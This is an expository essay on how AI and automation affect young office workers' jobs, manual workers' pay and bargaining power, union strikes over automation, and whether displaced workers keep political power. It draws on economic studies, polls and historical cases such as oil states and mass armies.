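Rising interest rates could have produced much the same pattern without AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and a firm that stops expanding can cut its hiring without dismissing anyone, which would hurt people looking for a first job most.

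Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with estimates of how strongly each occupation responded to interest rates before 2020. The most sensitive occupations, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is still about 18% after they account for this sensitivity. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. This is fairly strong evidence against interest rates as the main cause, but the estimates mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and the 2022 rate increases may have affected offices differently.

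Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree in each occupation shrinks the gap from about 18% to 9%. Employers may have found new graduates less attractive for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be especially good at what graduates learn from books, in which case the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Young people in exposed jobs that need no degree also fell behind, so education cannot be the whole explanation.

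*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem of timing. In the payroll data, too, exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic and then lost ground, but by November 2022 they were back to about their relative position of 2018 and 2019. If the decline had only been a return to normal, it should have ended then, yet it continued for more than three years.

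Similar declines have happened without AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public employment data to compare people aged 22 to 24 with people aged 35 to 44. In the industries now most exposed to AI, the younger group fell behind by about 16% between 2022 and the end of 2025, relative to the same age gap in other industries. Young workers in those industries also fell behind by about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 recession.

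In those recessions, older workers in the same industries lost jobs too, which did not happen this time. The recent decline is also unusually large for a period without a downturn. But when Meng and Chen reassigned the exposure labels at random within broad sectors, a gap this large appeared about one time in eight, so the observed gap could partly reflect which industries happen to count as exposed.

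The strongest evidence that AI has had little effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers, programmers and teachers. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not. They ruled out average effects of more than 2%, in either direction, on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

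Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. If AI were replacing junior staff, we would expect those workplaces to have cut their hiring most.

This study usefully measures who used AI instead of guessing from job descriptions. But its records end in December 2024, and AI has become much more capable since. Comparing users with non-users could also miss a change in bargaining power. An employer can threaten to replace workers with a machine without buying one, so if chatbots weakened all accountants equally, users and non-users would still earn the same.

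### Whether AI is already holding down pay

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), which newspapers covered widely in September 2026, does find an effect on pay. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment company Apollo, count an occupation as highly exposed if people have used Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. They compare pay before and after the start of 2023. From 2023 to 2025, real pay in these occupations was about 6.5% lower than it would have been if it had moved like pay in other occupations.

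Edlich and Slok's figure of 6.7 percentage points is the average gap in pay over the whole period after 2023, because their model estimates the level of pay. They describe it as slower wage growth, which could suggest a loss that repeats every year.

They also found no significant effect on the number of jobs, and suggested that firms are profiting from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. But the estimate for jobs is too imprecise to support this, because it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%.

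The study's main weakness is its sample. Edlich and Slok could match only 321 of roughly 800 occupations, and just 11 of these counted as highly exposed, according to Ifeng's *AI hasn't taken your job yet, but it is already hitting your wallet* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Dividing 11 occupations into groups produces strange results. Among service workers the estimated effect on pay is more than 20%, and among manual workers it is a fall of about 32%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. We therefore can't tell from the study whether manual workers are gaining. The government wage survey it uses also pools about three years of responses, so it is poorly suited to dating a sudden change.

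Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute objected in the same report that if AI makes software cheaper, customers can spend the savings on other things, which raises the pay of other workers. Part of the gap would then come from gains elsewhere rather than from losses among programmers. That would weaken the claim that AI is cutting pay, but it would be the kind of shift that Jones expects. Acemoglu, whom the report also quotes, sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly changed pay in any industry or group. But he expects the effect in the United States to show up more in pay than in employment, because the country's safety net is weak.

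Talk about AI may be weakening workers' bargaining power before the technology does. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) suggests that executives' constant predictions of replacement could scare employees out of asking for a raise or changing jobs. A strategist at JPMorgan says workers in exposed fields such as software and call centres have stopped demanding the pay they used to. The share of American workers who quit their jobs has fallen back to the level of the mid-2010s. A credible threat of automation would have these effects, but people also quit less when firms hire less for other reasons.

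The number of jobs in an occupation is a poor guide to how well its workers can bargain. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two clerical jobs that computers affected over the past 40 years. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their pay rose by 39%, and employment of stock clerks grew by 175% while their pay fell by 13%. Pay can rise when a machine takes over a job's simple tasks and leaves the ones that need expertise. It can fall when the machine takes over the expert tasks, because more people can then do the job.

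Radiologists are a recent example of workers in a strong position despite their exposure to AI. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and radiologists are in short supply. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and an ageing population needs more scans.

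Workers' share of output in American business outside farming fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Real wages and salaries were 0.4% lower in June than a year earlier. Jones predicted that workers' share would rise if AI made office work very cheap, but so far it has fallen. Economists had been recording declines for decades before ChatGPT, though, so AI may have little to do with the latest one.

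### Electricians and the data-centre boom

Construction pay is rising only slightly faster than pay in general. Construction workers' average hourly earnings grew by 4.2% in the year to September 2026, according to FRED's *Average Hourly Earnings of All Employees, Construction* (2026). The Associated General Contractors of America, an employers' association, calculates that construction workers earned 18.9% more than private-sector workers overall in January 2024, 18.6% more a year later and 19.7% more in January 2026. Construction pay therefore gained less than 1% on overall private-sector pay over those two years.

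In 2024, the median electrician in construction earned $29.53 an hour, slightly more than the median carpenter's $28.79, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures are too old to show whether the data-centre boom has since raised electricians' pay faster than other workers'.

Another official series covers all specialty trades, such as plumbing, roofing and electrical work. Their hourly pay rose by 1.6% after inflation in the year to November 2025, according to YCharts' *US Construction, Specialty Trade Contractors Real Average Hourly Earnings* (2026). From August 2022 to November 2025, it rose by only about 4%. In the earlier two-task example, manual pay rose by more than half even when all the office workers switched to manual jobs. But in that example machines increased the amount of cognitive work ninefold, and there has been no comparable increase in the work that building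 firms need.

Construction workers seem to be hard to find. Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026) reports a sharp decline in jobseekers with construction experience. Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026) reports that 3.6% of construction workers were unemployed in October, against 4.1% of all workers. But these are autumn figures, and construction unemployment rises in winter, when building slows down. In January 2026 it was 6.9%, well above the national rate.

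Openings, hires, quits and layoffs in construction were all higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Construction’s labor market turnover sped up in October*. The rise in openings and quits suggests that many workers have good alternatives, though the rise in layoffs suggests that others do not.

The split between types of building helps explain these mixed signals. According to the Associated General Contractors of America, trade contractors working on offices, factories, data centres and other non-residential buildings added about 40,000 jobs during 2025. Those working on homes lost about 40,000. Employment at electrical contractors grew by 1.4% that year, according to YCharts' *US Construction, Electrical Contractors Employees* (2026). In ENR's *Contractors Boosted Hiring in November, Adding 28,000 Workers*, the economist Anirban Basu attributes growth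 in the non-residential trades partly to data centres' need for electricians.

The same division continued in 2026. The Associated General Contractors of America reports in *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026) that only half of American metropolitan areas gained construction jobs in the year to September, and that demand came from data centres, power and factories. *Construction’s latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work* (Obando, 2026) describes slow demand outside the data-centre boom.

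The visible demand for manual workers comes mainly from companies building the equipment for AI. That looks more like the temporary building boom Binder described than the general rise in manual pay Jones expects. If cheap office work were making manual work more valuable everywhere, home builders should want more workers too, though high interest rates may be hiding such an effect by discouraging people from buying homes.

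Electricians who build data centres are in a good bargaining position for now. Their wages are a small part of the cost of a building full of expensive chips, and the owner loses a lot of money if the chips sit idle. These are two of the conditions under which Marshall's plasterers could do well. But running a data centre takes far fewer electricians than building one, so their leverage depends on companies continuing to build data centres.

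Most manual workers don't work in construction. Hotels, restaurants and health care have provided much of the recent growth in American employment, according to Ifeng, while technology and professional services have been cutting staff. This shows that demand for work done in person is holding up, but because these industries have added jobs at comparatively low pay, it isn't evidence that cooks and carers can bargain for more.

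### Where the missing office workers went

Manual workers' gains also depend on how many office workers join them. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP data fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. Some young people who would once have taken an office job must now be doing something else. But the study counts jobs and doesn't track people between occupations, so it cannot show whether a would-be accountant became an electrician. The least exposed jobs also include many in cleaning and health care.

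In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than others to change occupation, and the strongest movement was into IT support and clerical work. The earnings of those who moved grew about 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. These people seem to have used AI to get better office jobs, rather than having lost office jobs and retrained as plumbers.

Official unemployment figures for construction are little help in measuring how many office workers are trying to enter the trades, because they count unemployed people by their last job. A former accountant seeking an electrician's apprenticeship counts as unemployed in accounting. An apprenticeship also takes four or five years, so someone who gave up on office work in 2023 to start one would only now be close to qualifying. If many people made that choice, they could start to hold down electricians' pay just as the building boom ends.

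### How much a strike can stop

Pay figures show what individual workers can get, but not what a group could win by stopping work. The sociologist Luca Perrone used the term positional power for workers' ability to disrupt the rest of the economy because of their position in it. He measured it using tables of what each industry buys from and sells to the others. In *The Positional Power of American Labor, 1963–1977* (1989), Wallace, Griffin and Rubin applied the idea to the United States.

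A crane operator who goes on strike can stop a ship, and then the factories waiting for the parts on board, while a striking barber stops a few haircuts. Even if the two are equally skilled and equally hard to replace, the crane operator's employer will be under far more pressure to settle. Marshall's conditions concern the market for the workers' own product, and positional power adds the losses of everyone further along the supply chain.

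A strike that hurts the whole economy also gives the government a reason to step in. In 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, while supervisors and military controllers kept many planes flying. In December 2022, Congress imposed a contract on railway workers before they could strike. The power workers get from holding a critical position is therefore most useful when the government is unwilling to break the strike.

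Air traffic controllers do cognitive work, so this kind of power is not limited to manual workers. But automating office work could concentrate it among manual workers. If AI designs a building, orders the materials and pays the bills, the pipefitters may be the only people left who can stop the project.

Much office work depends on the machines that run AI, but the technicians who maintain them would have to strike at many data centres at once to stop it. A strike at one site would give them less power than it might seem, because a company can often move computing work to another site within seconds, which no port can do with a ship full of cargo.

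### What dockworkers and Hollywood unions won

Recent strikes by dockworkers, screenwriters and actors were all partly about automation, but they lasted very different lengths of time.

| | East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | Screenwriters | Film and television actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 3 days in 2024 | 148 days in 2023 | 118 days in 2023 |
| Work it stopped | Loading and unloading at ports from Maine to Texas | Writing scripts | Filming and publicity |
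| Main terms on automation | No fully automated equipment; extra jobs when employers add semi-automated cranes | AI cannot count as a writer; studios cannot make writers use it | Studios need consent to make a digital copy of an actor, and must pay for it |
| End of the contract | September 2030 | May 2026 | June 2026 |

About 45,000 dockworkers walked out on October 1, 2024. Within three days, employers raised their offer from a pay increase of about 50% over six years to one of 62%, and the union suspended the strike. The two sides left automation for later talks and settled it in January 2025, a week before the strike could have resumed.

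The dockworkers kept out a technology that already works. Ports such as Rotterdam have used automated vehicles and cranes since the 1990s, so American employers gave up real savings. They had little choice in the short run, because a whole coast of ports is hard to replace. Shippers can send some goods through the West Coast, but that costs more and takes longer.

Politics also helped the dockworkers. The strike began five weeks before a presidential election, and President Biden refused to use his legal power to suspend it. In December, President-elect Trump publicly sided with the union against automation. The contrast with the air traffic controllers suggests that the dockworkers' position would have given them much less bargaining power under a hostile government.

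West Coast dockworkers, who belong to a different union, agreed in their 2008 contract to let employers automate terminals in return for maintenance work on the new equipment. Several terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated. Dockworkers on the two coasts had similar positional power and faced similar technology, but the outcomes differed, which supports the view that institutions matter as well as the order of automation.

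Hollywood's writers had to stay on strike for almost five months. A studio without new scripts can still show old films, buy foreign programmes and shoot the scripts it already has. The pressure on studios grew when the actors also went on strike in July 2023, because studios could then no longer film most finished scripts.

Writers won the right to know whether material a studio gives them came from AI, and studios agreed that AI output would not reduce a writer's credit or pay. The contract also set a minimum number of writers for many television shows. This minimum resembles the dockworkers' guarantee of jobs alongside new cranes, and may protect employment better than the AI rules do.

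The actors' terms are looser in one important respect. A studio can use a synthetic performer who resembles nobody in particular without an actor's consent, as long as it notifies the union and gives it a chance to bargain. Some members thought the protection against AI was too weak. Of the actors who voted, 78% approved the contract, compared with 99% of the writers who voted on theirs.

The studios probably gave up less than the port employers did. In 2023, AI could not write a film that audiences would pay to see, so promising not to treat it as a writer did little to restrict the studios at the time. The promise also binds only the companies that signed. A new company without union members could use AI to make films and sell them to the same viewers, whereas a new shipping company would still need a port.

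Both Hollywood contracts ended in 2026, so the unions had to defend their terms after only three years, when AI was much better. The dockworkers do not have to defend theirs until 2030. Long contracts are especially valuable to workers whose outside options are getting worse, because employers cannot use better machines as leverage to renegotiate until the contract ends.

These strikes don't prove that manual workers have more power than cognitive workers. The dockworkers did better largely because of where they work, an advantage few other manual workers have. No machine could do the work of California's grape pickers, but growers could replace them with other workers and customers could do without grapes.

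### Which workers have a union

Positional power is hard to use without an organization that can call a strike. In 2024, about 10% of American employees belonged to a union. The share was about a third in teaching and library jobs, close to 30% among police, firefighters and guards, roughly 15% in construction trades, and under 5% in computer jobs.

Programmers are therefore badly placed to resist automation together, as the Brookings report on exposed occupations suggests. But unions are also rare in some of the manual jobs that AI cannot yet do. In both farming and food preparation, fewer than one in twenty workers belongs to a union, so these workers could find it hard to use a labour shortage to win a contract.

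Teachers are an exception to the pattern. Humlum and Vestergaard include them among the occupations most exposed to chatbots, and teachers are also among the most unionized workers in the United States. If unions can slow the automation of cognitive work, schools are a likely place to see it happen.

Meng and Chen looked for an effect of unions on young people's jobs. They compared states by union membership and by the presence of right-to-work laws, which let employees in a unionized workplace avoid paying the union. The comparison was inconclusive. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a strong union can protect its existing members by accepting a hiring freeze, which could make the decline in entry-level jobs worse.

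### What a real shift would look like

If Jones's account is right, manual pay should rise faster than office pay for several years, and in jobs well beyond data-centre building. The pay of cleaners, delivery drivers and plumbers who repair homes would be better evidence than electricians' pay, because data-centre builders do not compete for most of these workers. Manual workers should also be quitting more often to take better jobs, and employers should be raising pay even where they can find former office workers to train.

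The view that automating office work first weakens people sooner fits the drop in entry-level hiring, but experienced workers have not yet lost their jobs or much of their pay. The case would be much stronger if the decline spread to people in their thirties and forties while manual pay stayed flat. Average salaries could hide this at first, because an office that stops hiring lower-paid juniors has a higher average salary even if nobody gets a raise. The pay of people who stay in the same job, including bonuses, would be a better measure.

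Economists could test whether institutions matter more by comparing workers who do the same job exposed to automation with and without a union, or in countries with different labour laws. They would have to count the people who never got hired as well as those the union protected.

Electricians' pay after data-centre building slows down will be a useful test of whether cheap cognitive work has made manual work more valuable. If it still rises faster than office pay, the idea will be much more plausible. If it falls back, any gains electricians made during the boom will have come from building data centres.

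## Whether political power survives when office work is automated

Farm horses disappeared once tractors could do nearly all of their work. The economist Wassily Leontief suggested that the outcome might have been different if horses could have voted, as Frey, Berger and Chen recall in *Political machinery* (2018). Accountants can vote, and most are better educated and better connected than the farm workers whom machines replaced, so they may be able to win protection or compensation. But a vote may count for less once the government no longer needs the voter's work, taxes or military service.

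### What professionals have that farm workers lacked

English farm labourers in 1830 had no vote, and Southern states kept most Black sharecroppers from using theirs. Displaced professionals would start from a much stronger position. According to the Census Bureau, roughly three-quarters of American citizens with a bachelor's degree voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with about half of those with only a high school diploma.

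Professionals also have more money to give to campaigns, and they know more people in power. About half of US senators have a law degree. The political scientist Nicholas Carnes found that people from working-class jobs have never made up more than about 2% of Congress, although such jobs employ around half of the labour force. Doctors and lawyers have professional bodies that can defend licensing rules, whereas programmers have few organizations to bargain for them.

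UnHerd (2026) argues that losing office jobs will destabilize politics more than factory closures did, because journalists, lawyers and policy staff help persuade everyone else that the political system is legitimate. It points out that after the 2008 recession, many young graduates who were worse off than they expected joined the Occupy Wall Street protests or Bernie Sanders' presidential campaigns. But Sanders lost both nominations, so these movements are better evidence that educated people can get attention than that they can get what they want.

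Many of a professional's political advantages come with the job. A lawyer who loses her position can still vote, but she may have to stop donating to campaigns, and her former clients may stop returning her calls. So far, the clearest losses in American office work have been among people in their early twenties whom firms did not hire. They have little money and few contacts, and young people vote less than any other age group.

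Where office workers live may also weaken their political power. Factory jobs were concentrated in states such as Michigan, where a small shift in votes can decide a presidential election. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, five states account for about half of American use of Claude but only 38% of the working-age population. Using AI is different from losing a job to it, but if job losses follow the same pattern, many of the people affected will live in large cities that already vote heavily for one party.

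That party would usually be the Democrats. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, has predicted that AI will reduce the economic power of educated, mostly Democratic voters and increase that of working-class men. Bloom and Makridis tested part of this in *The Politics of AI* (2026), using survey data on 17,369 American workers. Democrats worked in occupations only slightly more exposed to AI, with an average exposure score of 0.46 against 0.43 for Republicans at the end of 2025. AI would therefore hurt many voters in both parties. However, angry Democrats who keep voting for Democrats would change fewer elections than factory workers who switched parties.

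### How factory robots changed votes

Industrial robots provide the best evidence on how people vote when machines take over their work. Frey and colleagues studied 3,108 American counties. They estimated how many robots each local labour market gained per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015, based on its mix of industries and how quickly each industry was adopting robots nationally. They then looked at how far each county moved towards the Republicans between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections.

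Places with many new robots might have turned to Donald Trump for other reasons, such as an unrelated local slump. Frey and colleagues therefore predicted each area's exposure to robots from the industries it had in 1980, and accounted for education, race, Chinese imports and differences between states. By this estimate, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure moved about 0.9 percentage points further towards Trump than a county at the 25th percentile. Without the 1980 data, the difference is about 0.4 points.

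These effects are small, but the margins in the 2016 election were small too. Frey and colleagues calculated what would have happened if exposure to robots had grown more slowly.

| Growth in exposure to robots | Michigan | Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | Clinton's electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 232 |
| 10% lower | −0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 248 |
| 75% lower | −2.92 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 258 |
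| 95% lower | −3.75 | −0.26 | −0.01 | 278 |

*State columns give Trump's lead over Hillary Clinton as a percentage of votes.*

Clinton needed 270 electoral votes and gets them only in the last row, where she wins Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point. A slightly smaller estimate would leave Trump as president. The study is fairly good evidence that robots moved votes, but weak evidence that they decided the election.

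County results also cannot show whether the people who switched were the ones whose work was at risk. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's exposure to robots, they estimated which jobs someone with that background would probably have had before robots spread, then combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was adopting robots. They did not rely on current jobs because a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would seem unexposed.

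People with high exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people with low exposure, again using the top- and bottom-quarter cut-offs. Bocconi University notes that this is a large gap, because such parties averaged only about 5% support in the sample. In an earlier version of the paper, Anelli and his co-authors also found that more exposed people were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

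Neither study tests whether these voters got better terms as a result. The politicians they turned to campaigned mainly on immigration and trade, not on slowing down robots or compensating the workers they replaced. Stanig told PsyPost that he suspects the decline of unions partly explains why economic distress led people to the radical right. If he is right, programmers might also express their anger through whichever party is available, since they have few unions to turn that anger into demands about their work.

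### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting American workers a priority (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, respondents on the whole expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs (Berkowitz 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

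People may think AI has taken more jobs than it has. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Axios notes that research suggests fewer jobs have actually been lost. Both could be true, because dozens of friends can know about the same layoff.

Blue Rose Research, the polling firm of Democratic data analyst David Shor, found in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) that 58% of respondents preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits, while 20% preferred incentives for those companies to innovate. Given a choice between ways to protect people from job losses, 54% wanted the government to make sure there were new jobs, and only 17% wanted it to give people money. This suggests that displaced workers may demand jobs rather than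 a basic income, even though there might be no useful jobs to create after full automation.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that the survey is a test of messages for Democrats. The last part of Blue Rose's presentation does rank videos by how much they increase support for the party. This doesn't make the answers false, but the wording of the questions matters a lot. For example, 56% were concerned that someone in their family would lose a job to AI within a year, while only 52% were concerned that someone would lose a job for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so mentioning AI seems to have made people sound more worried.

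### Why worry may not become a demand

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that a serious backlash has not begun. By the essay's standard, a backlash requires concrete demands for policies that would punish or restrict the industry, and the essay gives several reasons to think Americans were not making such demands.

AI was not a priority for most voters. In Blue Rose's January survey it ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other over the past year. When Fox News asked people in the spring to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1% named AI. The essay also describes a review of state bills from the past three years. Those about work mostly limited how employers could use AI to monitor staff or make decisions such as hiring, and none was designed for mass unemployment.

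People can also agree that something should be done without agreeing on what. According to the essay, people in both parties broadly support regulating AI in general, but when the questions are more specific, Democrats want the government to do more than Republicans do. In a poll for Working Families Power, a progressive group, 70% to 80% wanted the government to act on AI job losses, but the group complained to The New Republic that neither party was taking up the issue. Voters seem to have noticed, since 39% in the September poll trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

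Most workers also don't expect to lose out themselves. Only about 14% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans in Bloom and Makridis' data thought technology was likely to eliminate their own job within five years. Someone who thinks AI is bad for workers but not for her has little reason to campaign about it.

The essay predicts that a real backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each point of extra unemployment. Such a rise before the 2028 election could therefore reduce the Republican vote by about two points, which would have been enough to reverse Trump's win in 2024. The essay describes its unemployment threshold as arbitrary. But there is good evidence that job losses affect the votes of many more people than those who lose their jobs, because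 people judge the economy partly by what happens to their neighbours and others like them.

American unemployment fell over the year to November 2026, so this condition is far from being met. It may also be the wrong one to watch if AI automates office work first. A graduate who wanted to be an accountant and now works in a warehouse counts as employed. If enough displaced people find manual jobs, unemployment could stay low while millions earn less than they expected. Some of them would be angry, but politicians would have no single statistic showing how many.

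There is some evidence that people's demands change once a threat is real. A poll by The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already among the most exposed.

### The votes against data centres

On November 3, 2026, six months after the essay appeared, voters made concrete demands about data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 local ballot measures, all but one of which went against the industry. More than half were in Ohio, where five towns banned data centres outright and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

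Candidates also campaigned on the issue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to a tax break for data centres, which one research group expects to cost the state about $3.3 billion. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a pause in construction until the legislature could restrict it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) cites exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

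This is a backlash by the essay's definition, but it is not mainly about jobs. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes worries about energy bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. Many of these voters might have opposed a large warehouse or power station for the same reasons. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), voters most often named the economy (about 40%) and the state of democracy (about 30%) as the country's most important issue.

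The measures still matter for bargaining power, because AI companies need land and electricity, and a town can refuse both even if nobody there has a job that AI depends on. But a town's refusal gives it less leverage when many other towns say yes. Binder similarly argues that if one state regulates robots away, companies will build in a neighboring state. A statewide or national limit would be much harder to avoid than a single town's refusal.

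### Armies, taxes and the vote

Even if displaced office workers organized and won elections, governments might not have to listen to them for long. Binder argues that states have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has kept rulers accountable. A small country with automated factories could field more firepower than a much larger one without them. Carvalho recalls that the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan, some of the most skilled swordsmen in the world, lost their place in society once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them.

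The best-known evidence that military service gives ordinary people power comes from taxes. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries. They found that giving more people the vote did little by itself to raise taxes on the rich, but fighting a war with a mass army raised them a lot. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage explain this by fairness. When ordinary families had to send their sons to fight, it was hard to argue that rich families, some of whom were profiting from the war, should not pay higher taxes.

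Governments have needed mass armies for only part of modern history. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage tracked the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. In the nineteenth century, railways made it possible to move and supply huge armies. In the late twentieth, missiles and other precise long-range weapons made armies of that size less useful. If ordinary people's claim on the rich came from military service, technology had begun to weaken it decades before AI.

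War is also expensive, so governments may have taxed the rich simply because they needed the money. But Britain's wars against Napoleon were expensive too, and its wartime income tax never took more than 10%. Sweden is a bigger problem for the theory, because it stayed out of both world wars but had top tax rates above 80% by the late 1970s. Strong unions and a long-governing labour party are a more obvious explanation there.

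The link between armies and the right to vote is weaker. Military service can support a claim to political rights, but governments can reject the claim. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions had served, and Swedish reformers had campaigned with the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, and most of the Black Southerners who served among more than a million Black Americans in the Second World War still could not vote twenty years later.

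The period after mass armies shrank is more reassuring. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and most of western Europe followed by the early 2000s. None of these countries took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers. The top American tax rate fell from 70% to 28% during the 1980s, as Scheve and Stasavage's theory would predict, though tax cuts had many other causes. But all of these governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, so these cases show only what happened when governments stopped needing them as soldiers.

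### What oil money does to democracy

Oil states come closer to the situation that Binder and the essays on the intelligence curse warn about, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

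But countries with a lot of oil differ from others in many ways, and some had authoritarian governments long before they found it. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using records from as far back as 1800. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and some results suggested that they became more democratic.

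Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had taken most of the profits until the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil. Only then could rulers live on the money. After nationalization, Andersen and Ross again found, oil made it harder for countries to become democratic. This answer is plausible, and it matters for AI because it suggests that oil's political effect depends on who collects the income. AI profits that stay with private companies could make those companies powerful while leaving the government dependent on taxpayers.

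Most of this research is about dictators who stay in power rather than established democracies that fail. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Kuwait is a more worrying example. Oil pays for most of the government's budget, foreigners do most of the work, and citizens have elected a parliament for much of the time since 1963. That parliament had real power to question ministers, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years, as earlier rulers had done twice. Citizens kept their subsidies and public-sector jobs. They had a good living even though the state did not need their taxes, but their right to vote was much less secure.

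### Pensioners who kept their benefits

Retired people are the strongest counterexample to the idea that only useful people have political power. They do little paid work, pay less tax than they used to, and will never serve in the army, but few politicians dare to cut their pensions. When President Reagan proposed large cuts to early-retirement benefits in 1981, the Senate rejected them 96 to 0. In 2005, President Bush's party controlled both chambers of Congress, but he could not get a vote on his plan to move part of Social Security, the public pension system, into private accounts.

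The political scientist Andrea Campbell explains in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) how Social Security helped create this power. It gave older people enough money and free time to take part in politics, and a benefit they all wanted to defend. They became the most politically active age group in the country. If this is right, displaced office workers who received a payment could also organize to defend it, as long as they won it while they still had enough influence.

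Small and shrinking groups can also keep what they have. The farm bloc did. In 2019, when American coal mines employed only about 50,000 people, Congress rescued the pension fund of roughly 90,000 retired miners.

But pensioners depend on the economy's need for work more than they seem to. Nearly everyone expects to grow old, and people whose parents lose their pensions may have to support them. Retirees can also claim they earned their benefits by working, which a graduate who was never hired could not. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay otherwise pessimistic about AI's effect on people's power, accepts that older people are very powerful without jobs. It suggests they keep that power because the people with jobs and weapons don't want chaos. If so, other people's leverage protects pensioners, and full automation would remove that protection.

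Greece shows what can happen when a government depends on money from people who don't need its citizens' votes. After 2010, foreign governments and the International Monetary Fund lent Greece money on condition that it cut spending. Greek governments of both left and right cut pensions repeatedly, even though pensioners protested and voted. A country that depended on a few foreign AI companies for its revenue could be in a similar position.

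### Who could refuse, and who would organize them

*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that a group has political power only if its members can coordinate and can either withhold work or use violence. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too poor and scattered to act together. The world's podcasters could easily coordinate a strike, but nothing important would stop.

By this reasoning, most office workers have never had much leverage of their own. The essay suggests that they benefit from the power of lorry drivers and dockworkers to shut down the economy. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, but strikes in the other 20% can still paralyse the country. If AI automates office work first, manual workers can still strike, and police and soldiers can still refuse to act against them. If machines replaced manual workers and soldiers first, office workers might keep their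 jobs but lose this protection. On this point, automating cognitive work first looks safer.

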